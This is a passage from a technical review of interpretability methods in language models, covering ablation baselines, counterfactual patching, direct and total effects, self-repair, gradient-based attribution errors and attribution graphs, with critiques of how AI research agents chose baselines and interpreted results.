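Li and Janson measured this in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. For the median component, optimal ablation did only 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. So at least two thirds of the damage the older methods measured on a typical component was spoofing. Optimal ablation's ranking of components was also the closest to counterfactual patching's, with a rank correlation of 0.91, against 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation. This agreement doesn't prove that either ranking is right. However, optimal ablation requires fitting the constants by gradient descent, and even the best constant may mislead the model a little.

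Adding random noise is another way to corrupt a model's computation. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared it with replacing a word or phrase with a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". They ran the model on the corrupted prompt and restored one component at a time from the clean run. On factual questions in GPT-2 XL, the most important group of MLP layers seemed two to five times as important with noise as with replacement.

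On the indirect-object task, Zhang and Nanda found tentative evidence that noise breaks the model's internal mechanisms. The name mover heads normally give 0.58 of their attention to the correct name, but with noise on the repeated name, they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the full logit difference after a word replacement but only about half of it after noise. Noise also made head 0.10, which helps with the task, look harmful. Zhang and Nanda recommend word replacement wherever it's possible.

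Noise can understate an effect as well as exaggerate it. When Li and Janson replaced noise with an optimal constant in GPT-2 XL, the measured effect of one group of late attention layers rose from about 20% to 43%, while the average for a stretch of middle layers fell from 7% to 2%. In that experiment, noise had made the important layers harder to locate.

Patching in values from real prompts can also cause problems. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention, including patching, often push a model away from its natural activations. A patch combines a component from one run with the rest of another run. If two quantities always rise and fall together in normal use, changing only one creates a combination that doesn't occur in normal use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a related finding that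 the interaction effects mixed into a patching estimate grow with the distance between the original and inserted activations. This is a reason to prefer counterfactual prompts that change little.

Software can look for unusual values. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying reward models, fits a normal distribution to each component's ordinary outputs and measures how far a patched value $a$ lies from it:

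$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

The library flags any patch with $D$ above 2, and calls a flagged patch "pernicious" if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in the model's output. In the worked example, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, so zero has a $D$ of 1.5 and passes, although the head never outputs it. In 64 dimensions, a threshold of 2 would flag nearly everything, because ordinary values of a normal distribution have a $D$ of about 8. Patching a component that matters should also have a large effect, even if the patch isn't misleading. The check can identify patches that deserve a second look, but it can't determine which ones misled anyone.

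Sometimes the choice of baseline makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating a set of attention heads made the model return to ordinary addition, whether the baseline was zero, the mean or prompt-specific.

In other cases the conclusion depends on the choice of baseline. *Many Circuits, One Mechanist* (2026) tested whether circuits work better on the kind of input used to extract them. With resampling, they did in every model. With mean ablation, the advantage wasn't statistically significant in any model, and with zero ablation it reversed in two. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) relies on zero ablation but repeats its main experiments with mean ablation, because zero is an arbitrary value to the model. Mechanist could have run the same check on the attention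 head it studied.

### Prompts that differ in one respect

A counterfactual patch carries over everything in the component's output that differs between the two prompts. Suppose the original prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the experimenter patches in a head's output from "When Alice and Bob went to the park, Alice sold a book to". If the model's answer shifts, the patch has a real effect, but the experimenter can't tell whether it came from the change in the names, the place, the verb, the object or the position of the repeated name.

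Smaller changes give clearer answers:

| Counterfactual prompt | What changes about the repeated name |
|---|---|
| "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" | Which name it is, and where it first appeared |
| "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to" | Which name it is |
| "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Where it first appeared |

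If a head's output from the third prompt shifts the answer and its output from the second doesn't, the head probably carries position.

The choice of word to change also affects which components patching detects. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second occurrence of the repeated name, they detected at most one of the three main name mover heads. When they changed the two names at the start of the sentence, they detected all three with almost every method. They recommend trying several words, since each change traces different information through the model.

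Good pairs usually need to match token for token except at a few positions. Li and Janson point out that designing them takes ingenuity and is subjective, and that some behaviours may have no suitable pair.

Choosing a baseline is even harder for long tasks. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) studied web-browsing agents that hallucinate page elements, and made counterfactuals by removing the action the agent had originally chosen. Only 38% of these changes led to a hallucination at that step. One step later, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs just 28% of the time, and the two runs were on largely different pages, so an activation copied from one run to the other would have carried over the whole difference between the pages.

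### The baselines that agents chose

An agent that writes its own prompt pairs chooses its own baselines. The agent that Haklay and colleagues built on Claude Opus 4.1 can choose a baseline only this way, because its patching tool always requires a counterfactual prompt and it has no tool for zero or mean ablation. It decides what the prompts contain and which positions to patch, and its instructions encourage it to write new counterfactuals rather than reuse the task's prompts.

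The example in the tool's documentation is a poor one because its counterfactual changes both sentences of the prompt. The original prompt is "The capital city of France is Paris. The capital city of Italy is", and the counterfactual replaces France and Paris with Austria and Vienna, and Italy with Germany. The example then patches the position of the final country. An attention head at that position may have picked up information from the first sentence, so an effect could come from either change. Changing only Italy would be better. If an agent copies this pattern, the people who wrote the tool are partly at fault.

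The agent's documentation also describes a component as necessary if patching it lowers the probability of the right answer. That doesn't follow, since the patch might have lowered the probability by inserting a wrong signal. In Llama-3-8B, for example, counterfactual patches to the layer-29 MLP moved the logits towards the wrong answer, but removing the MLP did not reduce accuracy.

In a published trace, the agent investigates head 9.9, one of the name movers. It plans to take the head's output from a prompt where the head attends to one person and patch it into a prompt where the head attends to another. This is a sensible way to test whether the head carries a name, as long as little else differs between the prompts.

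Its interpretation of the result is weaker. It reports that patching didn't transfer specific names, and concludes that the head encodes position or structure rather than identity. But Wang and colleagues had found that name movers copy the name they attend to. The tool probably contributed to the mistake, because it reports changes in probability. If the new name starts at a probability of 0.001 and the patch raises its logit by 2, its probability only reaches about 0.007. An agent could easily take that for no transfer, although the odds have risen sevenfold. Similarly, Zhang and Nanda had warned that when corruption drives the right answer's probability close to zero, a probability-based measure can't detect heads that push it down further. They recommend the logit difference instead.

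The final report on head 9.9 also states that "ablation" lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.08 to 0.16. The agent's only intervention was counterfactual patching, so a reader might wrongly take the drop as the effect of removing the head's information. Human researchers are often vague about this too, and *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that they often leave the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution unstated.

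The same report claims that the head works for human names but not for companies. One of the agent's test prompts was about "the company" and "the client". Unlike "Mary" and "John", these are not people, but they are also ordinary nouns with an article, so if the head responds differently to them, the cause could be grammar. A sentence about Google and Apple would have been a better comparison. The agent's prompts with unusual verbs carry less risk. If the head behaves the same way despite several changes at once, that is good evidence that it works in general. The changes are a problem only if its behaviour differs.

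HyVE has more freedom because it writes its own code. Its instructions suggest activation patching, mean ablation and interchange interventions (another name for swapping in activations from a different input). Neither that list nor any of the published validation plans names zero ablation. Three of the plans use mean ablation, probably partly because the instructions suggest it. HyVE can also call a ready-made ablation function, but the paper doesn't specify which value that function inserts.

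HyVE's best choice was its two-way patch on the layer that detects "x" in the fraction-of-"x" model. The two letters it used differ in exactly the property the hypothesis is about, and the model produces both swapped values, so the patch is close to an ideal counterfactual.

Mean ablation also suits HyVE's claim that the attention head in the same model writes the running fraction, because the planned test compares ablation's effect across sequences with different fractions. If the head writes a constant plus an amount proportional to the fraction, mean ablation cancels the constant, and the remaining difference should rise steadily with the fraction.

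The plan for the spam detector is harder to judge because the published version doesn't specify which words go into neuron 31's average. Averaging over all words would remove most of the difference between spam and other words. If the average included only spam words, the neuron would stay near its usual value for spam, and HyVE might conclude that it does nothing even though the model relies on it.

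Agents that write their own code can also fail to insert the baseline they intend. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared two implementations of zero ablation on a copying task. The correct one zeroes a head's values before the layer's output projection, which mixes the heads together. The naive one zeroes a slice of the vector after the projection, when no slice belongs to a single head. Both run without an error message, but their measured effects were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had none in common.

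### Counting baseline errors

No published study appears to have counted how often agents choose a poor baseline. The validation-plan scores from Khan and colleagues come closest, but a plan can lose points for many other reasons. The published traces are too few to estimate a rate from, and researchers usually pick them to illustrate a point.

A proper count would start with every intervention from a complete run, including the failed ones. For each one, researchers would record the claim under test, the inserted value, the prompts it came from, and whether the agent or the tool made each choice. Two raters would then answer narrow questions, which should produce more agreement than a single overall score:

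- Does the baseline answer the question that the claim raises?
- For a mean, does the set of prompts include cases with and without the property under test?
- For a counterfactual, does anything relevant differ besides that property?
- Did the code insert the intended value in the intended place?

A poor baseline does not always change the conclusion, so a program could rerun each intervention with the other baselines and record how often the verdict switches between "support" and "refute". Giving human researchers the same tasks and tools would help separate agents' errors from limits of the method. If people choose baselines equally badly with a tool that only accepts counterfactual prompts, a more capable agent may not help much.

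The sample wouldn't need to be very large. One run of HyVE covers 163 components, with at least one planned intervention for each. If a fifth of the baselines were poor, one run would be enough to estimate that rate to within about 6 percentage points, assuming the components are independent.

The count should include naturally trained models as well as planted circuits. Training a planted circuit fixes how it responds to patches, but not how it responds to replacing its activations with zeros or averages. An agent that always used counterfactual patches would therefore look better on planted circuits than it might on a naturally trained model.

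## Direct effects, total effects and components that compensate

Even with a sound baseline, an agent can misread the effect it measures. Removing a component changes the input to every later component that depends on it, and some of those may then change their output. The measured effect combines the loss of the removed component's own contribution with these later changes, and the two can cancel.

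### Three kinds of effect

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) defined the effects that interpretability researchers now measure. One of its examples is a contraceptive pill that may cause blood clots but also prevents pregnancy, which itself makes clots more likely. The *direct effect* of the pill is the change in clot risk with pregnancy held fixed. The *indirect effect* is the change in risk that comes from fewer pregnancies, and the *total effect* is the whole change. Because the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs, the total could be close to zero even if the pill is dangerous for a woman who wouldn't have become pregnant anyway.

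In a language model, let $Y(x, z)$ be the output when a component writes $x$ and the later components write $z$, and let $Z(x)$ be what the later components write in response to $x$. If an intervention changes the component's output from $x_0$ to $x_1$, then:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= Y(x_1, Z(x_1)) - Y(x_0, Z(x_0))\\
\text{direct effect} &= Y(x_1, Z(x_0)) - Y(x_0, Z(x_0))\\
\text{indirect effect} &= Y(x_0, Z(x_1)) - Y(x_0, Z(x_0))
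\end{aligned}$$

In a linear system, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, but in other systems they may not. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when given a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. Giving the drug while withholding aspirin has no effect, so the direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone does nothing either, the indirect effect is also zero, yet the drug cures the patient. An agent therefore can't always calculate one effect by subtracting the other from the total.

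*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied these definitions to language models in a study of gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%. Changing "nurse" to "man" therefore raised the ratio of "he" to "she" from 0.14 to 13.1. To measure how much of this change passed through a particular neuron, Vig and colleagues kept the word "nurse" but gave the neuron the value it had for "man".

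That experiment is an activation patch, and they called its result an indirect effect because it is the part of the *word's* effect that passes through the neuron. Researchers who study circuits usually treat the *component* as the cause, so they call the same result a total effect. Both names are correct, but "indirect effect" is ambiguous in a report that doesn't name the cause.

### A backup component in numbers

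Suppose a model's logit difference is A + B, where A and B are the outputs of two components and B = max(0, 3 − A). B is a backup that raises the total to 3 when A falls below 3. Normally A is 3, so B is 0.

| Experiment | A | B | Logit difference | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3 | 0 | 3 | |
| Set A to zero and let B respond | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 (total effect) |
| Set A to zero and hold B at its original value | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 (direct effect) |
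| Keep A and give B the value it takes without A | 3 | 3 | 6 | +3 (indirect effect) |
| Set both to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

A normally produces the answer, and B takes over if A is removed. An agent that measures only the total effect might report that A is useless, although A supplies the entire logit difference in the intact model. If the agent measures only the direct effect, it might report that A is necessary, although the model does just as well without it. To show how A and B actually work, the agent needs more than one experiment, including one that removes both components.

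In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to name the *estimand*, the exact quantity they want to estimate, before making a causal claim. In the example, zeroing A alone does change the logit difference by 0, but that is a different claim from "A is unimportant", which is false in the intact model.

### Which tool measures which effect

Ordinary ablation and activation patching measure total effects, since every later component recomputes after the change.

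*Direct logit attribution* measures what a component writes straight to the output. It requires no intervention. For the Mary and John sentence, one takes the head's output $c$ at the final position and calculates

$$\frac{c \cdot (w_{\text{Mary}} - w_{\text{John}})}{\sigma}$$

Here $w_{\text{Mary}}$ and $w_{\text{John}}$ are the directions that the model's last step uses to score the two names, and $\sigma$ is the factor by which the model rescales the residual stream just before scoring. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows analytically that this kind of reading gives the size of the direct effect of zeroing the component, provided $\sigma$ keeps its original value. The logit lens applies the same reading to the whole residual stream partway through the model. Neither method can detect information that only a later component will use.

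Measuring only direct effects can hide a component completely. Only attention heads move information between positions, so a component that acts at an earlier word has no direct effect on the next token. The duplicate token heads in the indirect-object circuit act at the second "John", so direct logit attribution gives them a score of exactly zero. Yet when Wang and colleagues altered the position information that these heads and the induction heads send on, the logit difference fell at least 88% as far as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads.

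*Path patching*, which Wang and colleagues introduced, isolates one route through the model. They ran the model on the original sentence and replaced a head's output with its output from a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the route to the logits. The other heads kept their original values. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 this way sharply lowered the logit difference, so Wang and colleagues identified them as name movers. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so they called these heads negative name movers. They then patched the routes into the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends, and found the four S-inhibition heads.

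Their "direct" route excluded other attention heads but let MLP layers respond. If B in the worked example were an MLP layer, this kind of path patch would measure an effect of 0 for A, while direct logit attribution would measure 3. An agent that reports a "direct effect" therefore has to state which components it held fixed.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any set of paths. Each path gets its own copy of the input, so it can receive a different prompt without affecting the others. The paper tested the standard account of induction heads, in which an earlier head records what the previous token was and an induction head uses that record to continue a repeated phrase. In a two-layer model, the paths in that account explained only 28.2% of what the induction heads contributed. Adding paths through other first-layer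 heads raised the figure to 48.6%, so the standard account had the right heads but left out paths that carry much of the effect.

### How real models compensate

The backup heads in the indirect-object circuit can't all be spare copies of the same component, because they behave differently. Wang and colleagues identified them by removing the name movers, repeating their path patching, and selecting the eight heads with the largest direct effect on the output. Four closely resembled name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one attended more to the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subject of the clause.

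Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, which rules out dropout as a general explanation. They had the model complete 1,209 factual statements, removed one layer's attention output at a time, and compared the total effect with the direct effect.

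For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect, even though removal should also disrupt the later layers that rely on it. When a middle layer was removed, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect and traced it to two changes. A later attention layer contributed more, and late MLP layers that normally reduce the leading answer's logit reduced it less.

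The second change should be interpreted differently. Suppose A writes 10 and a later component always cancels 70% of it by writing −7, so the logit difference is 3. Zeroing A also removes the cancellation, and the difference falls to 0. The direct effect is −10, the indirect effect is +7 and the total effect is −3. Nothing has replaced A, so the total effect is a fair measure of A's contribution to the model's output, and the direct effect exaggerates it. With a true backup, the total effect is misleading. To tell the cases apart, an agent has to check what the later component was writing before the ablation, which is nothing for the backup and −7 for the canceller.

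Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for compensation outside narrow tasks. They removed single attention heads while models read ordinary training text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B, and defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the total effect on the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

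Many late heads showed self-repair in every model family tested. The repair was rarely complete on average, and it varied a great deal from token to token. Sometimes the model predicted the correct token more strongly without the head.

Part of the repair came from rescaling rather than from other components. Before the model scores tokens, it divides the residual stream by a factor that grows with the stream's size. Removing a head often shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes the divisor 2% smaller. The new logit is about 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.8, so the rescaling has offset more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure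 only indicative. The rescaling also depends on the choice of baseline. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, zero ablation shrank the divisor every time, while resampling did so 91% of the time.

An easy way to reduce the effect of the rescaling is to measure a logit difference instead of a single logit. The rescaling multiplies both, but differences are usually much smaller than logits. A 2% increase adds only 0.08 to a difference of 4. Rushing and Nanda also suggest freezing the divisor, avoiding zero ablation and using path patching.

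Papers from late 2026 disagree about how much of the remaining repair is real replacement. *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, which covers four instruction-tuned models and the indirect-object circuit, argues that apparent self-repair is the release of opposition already present in the intact model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both processes in Pythia-410M. Removing ten retrieval heads one by one made backup heads contribute more and almost stopped other heads from suppressing copied tokens.

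Cancellation also occurs when nothing has been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The pattern is absent from GPT-2, the model in which the best-known circuits were found. An agent that learned its methods from the GPT-2 literature may therefore trust measurements of direct effects too much in newer models.

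Components don't always compensate for one another. When Vig and colleagues patched all the attention heads at once, the effect differed by at most 11.3% from the sum of the heads' separate effects, which leaves little room for compensation between heads. Rushing and Nanda argue that circuit analysis mainly needs to establish whether a component matters, and that a few components matter so much more than the rest that partial compensation seldom hides them. They expect mistakes with borderline components, and with narrow sets of prompts on which compensation may be complete. Agents usually work with narrow sets of prompts, such as those in the indirect-object task, where removing all the name movers reduced performance by just 5%.

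### The arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B

The indirect-object circuit is too well known to show whether an agent can detect a backup component. When Haklay and colleagues asked GPT-5 about the circuit, it named head 10.10 as a backup name mover from memory. The planted circuits aren't a much better test, because they follow short programs that generally have no backup component for a step.

The ten-component arithmetic circuit that Khan and colleagues studied in Llama-3-8B is a better test. It was published after the reported training cutoffs of the agents' models, and Khan and colleagues deliberately kept several redundant components in it. The accuracies below come from 99 sums that the intact model gets right.

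Three heads carry the third number to the final position, where the model produces the answer. They back each other up:

| Heads already removed | Accuracy | Head removed next | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 15.3 | 74.7% |
| None | 100% | 15.31 | 98.0% |
| 15.3 | 74.7% | 15.31 | 41.4% |
| 15.3 and 15.31 | 41.4% | 16.1 | 12.1% |

Removing head 15.31 lowers performance by 2 points in the intact model and by 33 points when head 15.3 has already been removed. This real model shows the same pattern as the worked example, but with a second backup behind the first.

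Four other components look important under the logit lens but have little effect when removed. For the MLP layers, the lens almost reverses the order of importance:

| MLP layer | Sums for which the lens puts the answer in its top five | Accuracy with the layer's output set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.1% | 73.7% |
| 29 | 39.4% | 100% |
| 31 | 56.6% | 99.0% |

Layer 31 is the model's last, so no later component can be compensating for it. It adds about 15.7 to the logit of the right answer, but it also adds between 14.5 and 15.1 to the logits of the numbers in the question and the sums of any two of them. The explanation is probably that the layer promotes numbers in general, after earlier components have determined which one is right. An agent could see this by comparing the layer's effect on the answer with its effect on other numbers. If the agent compared the answer with random tokens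 instead, whose logits the layer barely changes, the layer would appear to compute the sum.

The remaining two are attention heads, 26.3 and 28.18. Head 28.18 gives 44.5% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text and only 10.2% to the three numbers. Removing either head left accuracy at 100%.

Khan and colleagues ran their HyVE agent on three models. Three people rated each description, and the majority decided.

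| Model running HyVE | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Claude's work on head 16.1 shows how an agent can overcome the limits of a single ablation. The head attends mostly to the third number, so Claude hypothesized that it was a main carrier of that number and predicted that removing it would hurt accuracy. Accuracy didn't fall, so Claude rejected the hypothesis. It then proposed that the head was a backup that mattered only when heads 15.3 and 15.31 were removed. It removed all three together and saw a significant further drop in accuracy.

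HyVE gave Claude the list of components, an advantage it would lack in many investigations. Ten components form only 45 pairs, few enough to test them all. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 attention heads, which form more than half a million pairs. An agent that has to find the circuit itself would need some other evidence about which heads to remove together.

Gemini's main mistake was to treat signals that correlate with the answer as causes of it. Khan and colleagues mention two kinds, logit-lens readings and the positions that a head attends to. The logit lens can't account for all seven wrong descriptions, since only four components combine a strong lens signal with a weak causal effect. At least three of the errors concerned the heads that carry the numbers or the layer-20 MLP. For the heads, the attention pattern is easy to over-read. Head 16.1, for example, looks like a main carrier of the third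 number, but removing it shows that it isn't. Gemini's mistakes count as agent errors because Claude and GPT-5.4 avoided most of them with the same tools and instructions.

Ten components are too few to give a general error rate. Claude described eight correctly, which would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 44% to 97% if the components were independent. The real uncertainty is wider, because an agent that works out how one of the three backup-linked heads behaves has a good chance of working out the other two. The mix of components is also unusual, since six of the ten are either backups or have a misleading lens signal. Gemini might have scored much better on a circuit with fewer of these.

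The gap between Claude and Gemini on this circuit is too large to be due to chance, though it may not hold on other circuits. Claude and GPT-5.4 differ by only two components, which is too few to rank them.

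## Gradient estimates and attribution graphs read by agents

An agent that starts without a list of components has to search the whole model. Patching every attention head in Llama-3-8B takes 1,024 runs for each prompt, and testing individual neurons takes far more. Researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead. Language models now also read large graphs built from gradients, so an agent can describe a whole circuit before anyone has patched any part of it.

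### Estimating a patch from its gradient

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an internal value changes very slightly. *Attribution patching* assumes that the output keeps changing at that rate all the way to the counterfactual value:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M(a) \cdot (a' - a)$$

Here $M$ is the output metric, such as the logit difference, and $a$ and $a'$ are the component's outputs on the clean and counterfactual prompts. One ordinary run on each prompt gives $a$ and $a'$, and a single backward pass gives the gradients for every component.

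The estimate goes wrong when the output doesn't change at a steady rate. Suppose the output is $f(a) = \min(a, 1)$, which rises with $a$ until $a$ reaches 1 and then stays flat. The clean value of $a$ is 3 and the counterfactual value is 0.

| Method | Calculation | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patch | f(0) − f(3) = 0 − 1 | −1 |
| Attribution patching | Slope at 3 is 0, and 0 × (−3) = 0 | 0 |
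| Integrated gradients | Average slope from 3 to 0 is 1/3, and 1/3 × (−3) = −1 | −1 |

Attribution patching misses the component because the function is flat at the clean value. In the opposite direction, it overestimates the effect, predicting a rise of 3 instead of the actual 1, because the slope at 0 is 1. Something similar can happen when an attention head gives nearly all its attention to one token. A large change to the head's input can redirect its attention even though a tiny change has almost no effect.

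*Integrated gradients* averages the slope along the path between the two values, in practice by sampling a limited number of points. Sampling the example at 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 gives exactly −1, but sampling only at 2.25 and 0.75 gives −1.5. Every component also needs its own path, which brings back the computation that attribution patching was meant to avoid.

### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared gradient estimates with exact patches in models of up to 9 billion parameters. They traced most of the error to how the rest of the network responds, rather than to the patched neuron's own activation function. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the neuron's own curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Using the neuron's own curvature to correct the estimates gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

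Their correction adds a term for the curvature of the whole network:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{corrected}} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

where $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ with respect to $a$. If $f(a) = a^2$ and $a$ goes from 1 to 2, the output rises by 3. The gradient accounts for 2 and the curvature term supplies the missing 1. The extra term takes one more backward pass per component. When a patch is large the correction can overshoot, so a multi-step version divides the path into shorter steps and corrects each one.

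The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run (about 25 GPU-days) |
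| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Not run (about 25 GPU-days) |

No method did well on factual questions, possibly in part because of the choice of counterfactual. Zhang and Wang swapped names for the indirect-object task, but for factual questions they replaced one token with a random one, which may push activations further from their clean values. We therefore can't tell from the table whether factual recall itself is harder to estimate.

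Errors of this size can cause an agent to miss a relevant component. In GPT-2, head 4.11 belongs to the indirect-object circuit and ranks 7th by exact patching. Attribution patching underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th, so an agent that used attribution patching to choose 20 heads for closer study would leave out head 4.11. The one-step correction moves it up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score, the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the original estimate. Head 4.11 scores 1.32, above their suggested threshold of 0.3. In Pythia-410M, that threshold flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large. This is good enough for deciding which components to patch exactly. In the $\min(a, 1)$ example, the one-step correction would still give 0 because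 the function has no curvature at 3, but their rule flags any estimate of exactly zero.

Exact patches can also help correct the estimates for components that nobody has patched. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, observed that on a single prompt the errors of many components have the same sign. Their method patches a representative sample, finds the median error and adds it to every remaining estimate. If the sampled estimates are typically 0.02 too low, the others go up by 0.02. The remaining exact patches go to the components with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, this left 17% to 26% less error than using all the exact patches on the components with the largest estimates.

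Even a perfect estimate would only match the result of a single patch, so it would still understate backup components such as head 15.31 in the Llama-3-8B arithmetic circuit. Zhang, Zheng and Wang warn that accurate estimates for separate components don't guarantee a faithful circuit, meaning one that preserves the model's behaviour when only that circuit is left intact.

Sometimes gradient methods don't find a usable circuit. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied why language models close the wrong number of parentheses in code. In preliminary work they tried edge attribution patching, which estimates the effects of connections between components, but the resulting circuits weren't reasonably faithful. They switched to exact activation patching and, to reduce computation, searched only the attention heads and left every MLP layer in the circuit.

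This produced circuits with faithfulness scores of at least 0.9, where 1 means the circuit matches the full model. The circuit for closing three parentheses in CodeLlama-7b had 5 heads, while the one for closing two in GPT-2 XL had 8,179, counting the same head separately at each position. A circuit with thousands of parts explains very little, even though exact patching measured the effects properly.

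### What an attribution graph claims

An *attribution graph* describes how a model arrived at one output on one prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such graphs in three stages for Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small 18-layer model.

1. **Train transcoders.** A *transcoder* learns to reproduce what an MLP layer writes, using a large set of features of which only a few are active at a time. Many of these features respond to a recognizable concept, such as Texas. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues used, each feature reads from one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones.
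2. **Build a replacement model.** The transcoder takes the place of the MLP layers. On a set of moderately difficult prompts, the replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original only half of the time. For the prompt under study, the researchers therefore add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. They also freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at their original values, so the output now matches exactly.
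3. **Draw the graph.** The nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs and the *error nodes*, which contain what the transcoder failed to reproduce. Each edge is the source feature's activation multiplied by the weight connecting it to the target.

Because so much is frozen, the effects on each feature add together. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". In an example with invented numbers, a "Texas" feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 contributes 3.0 to a "say Austin" feature. A "capital" feature contributes 1.0 and an error node contributes 0.5, for a total of 4.5. The graph predicts that switching off "Texas" would lower the total to 1.5.

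That is a prediction about the replacement model. In the original model, attention patterns could change in response, and the MLP layers may compute "Austin" in a way that the transcoder doesn't reproduce. To test the edge, an agent has to switch off "Texas" in the original model and measure both "say Austin" and the final answer. If the answer changes but "say Austin" stays the same, "Texas" affects the answer through a path that doesn't include "say Austin".

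Ameisen and colleagues treated the graphs as hypotheses and tested many of them this way. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second feature of removing the first. When they changed activations in both models, the effects were fairly similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over further layers.

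One of their tests used the sum 36 + 59. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had kept the answer's tens digit and added 9 to itself to get the last digit. If the same pattern held, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

These experiments could have been stricter. The researchers kept attention patterns fixed during the interventions, usually changed whole groups of features, and typically reported the range of layers with the largest effect. A successful test is therefore better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

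Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graphs also don't show why the model attends to a particular token. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" contributed to the answer, but not that the model attended to that token because it had followed "Aunt". A graph of the Mary and John sentence would have the same problem, since the S-inhibition heads work mainly by changing where other heads attend.

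Error nodes can hide even more. In a graph for a disguised request to write malware, nearly every node on the disguised words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

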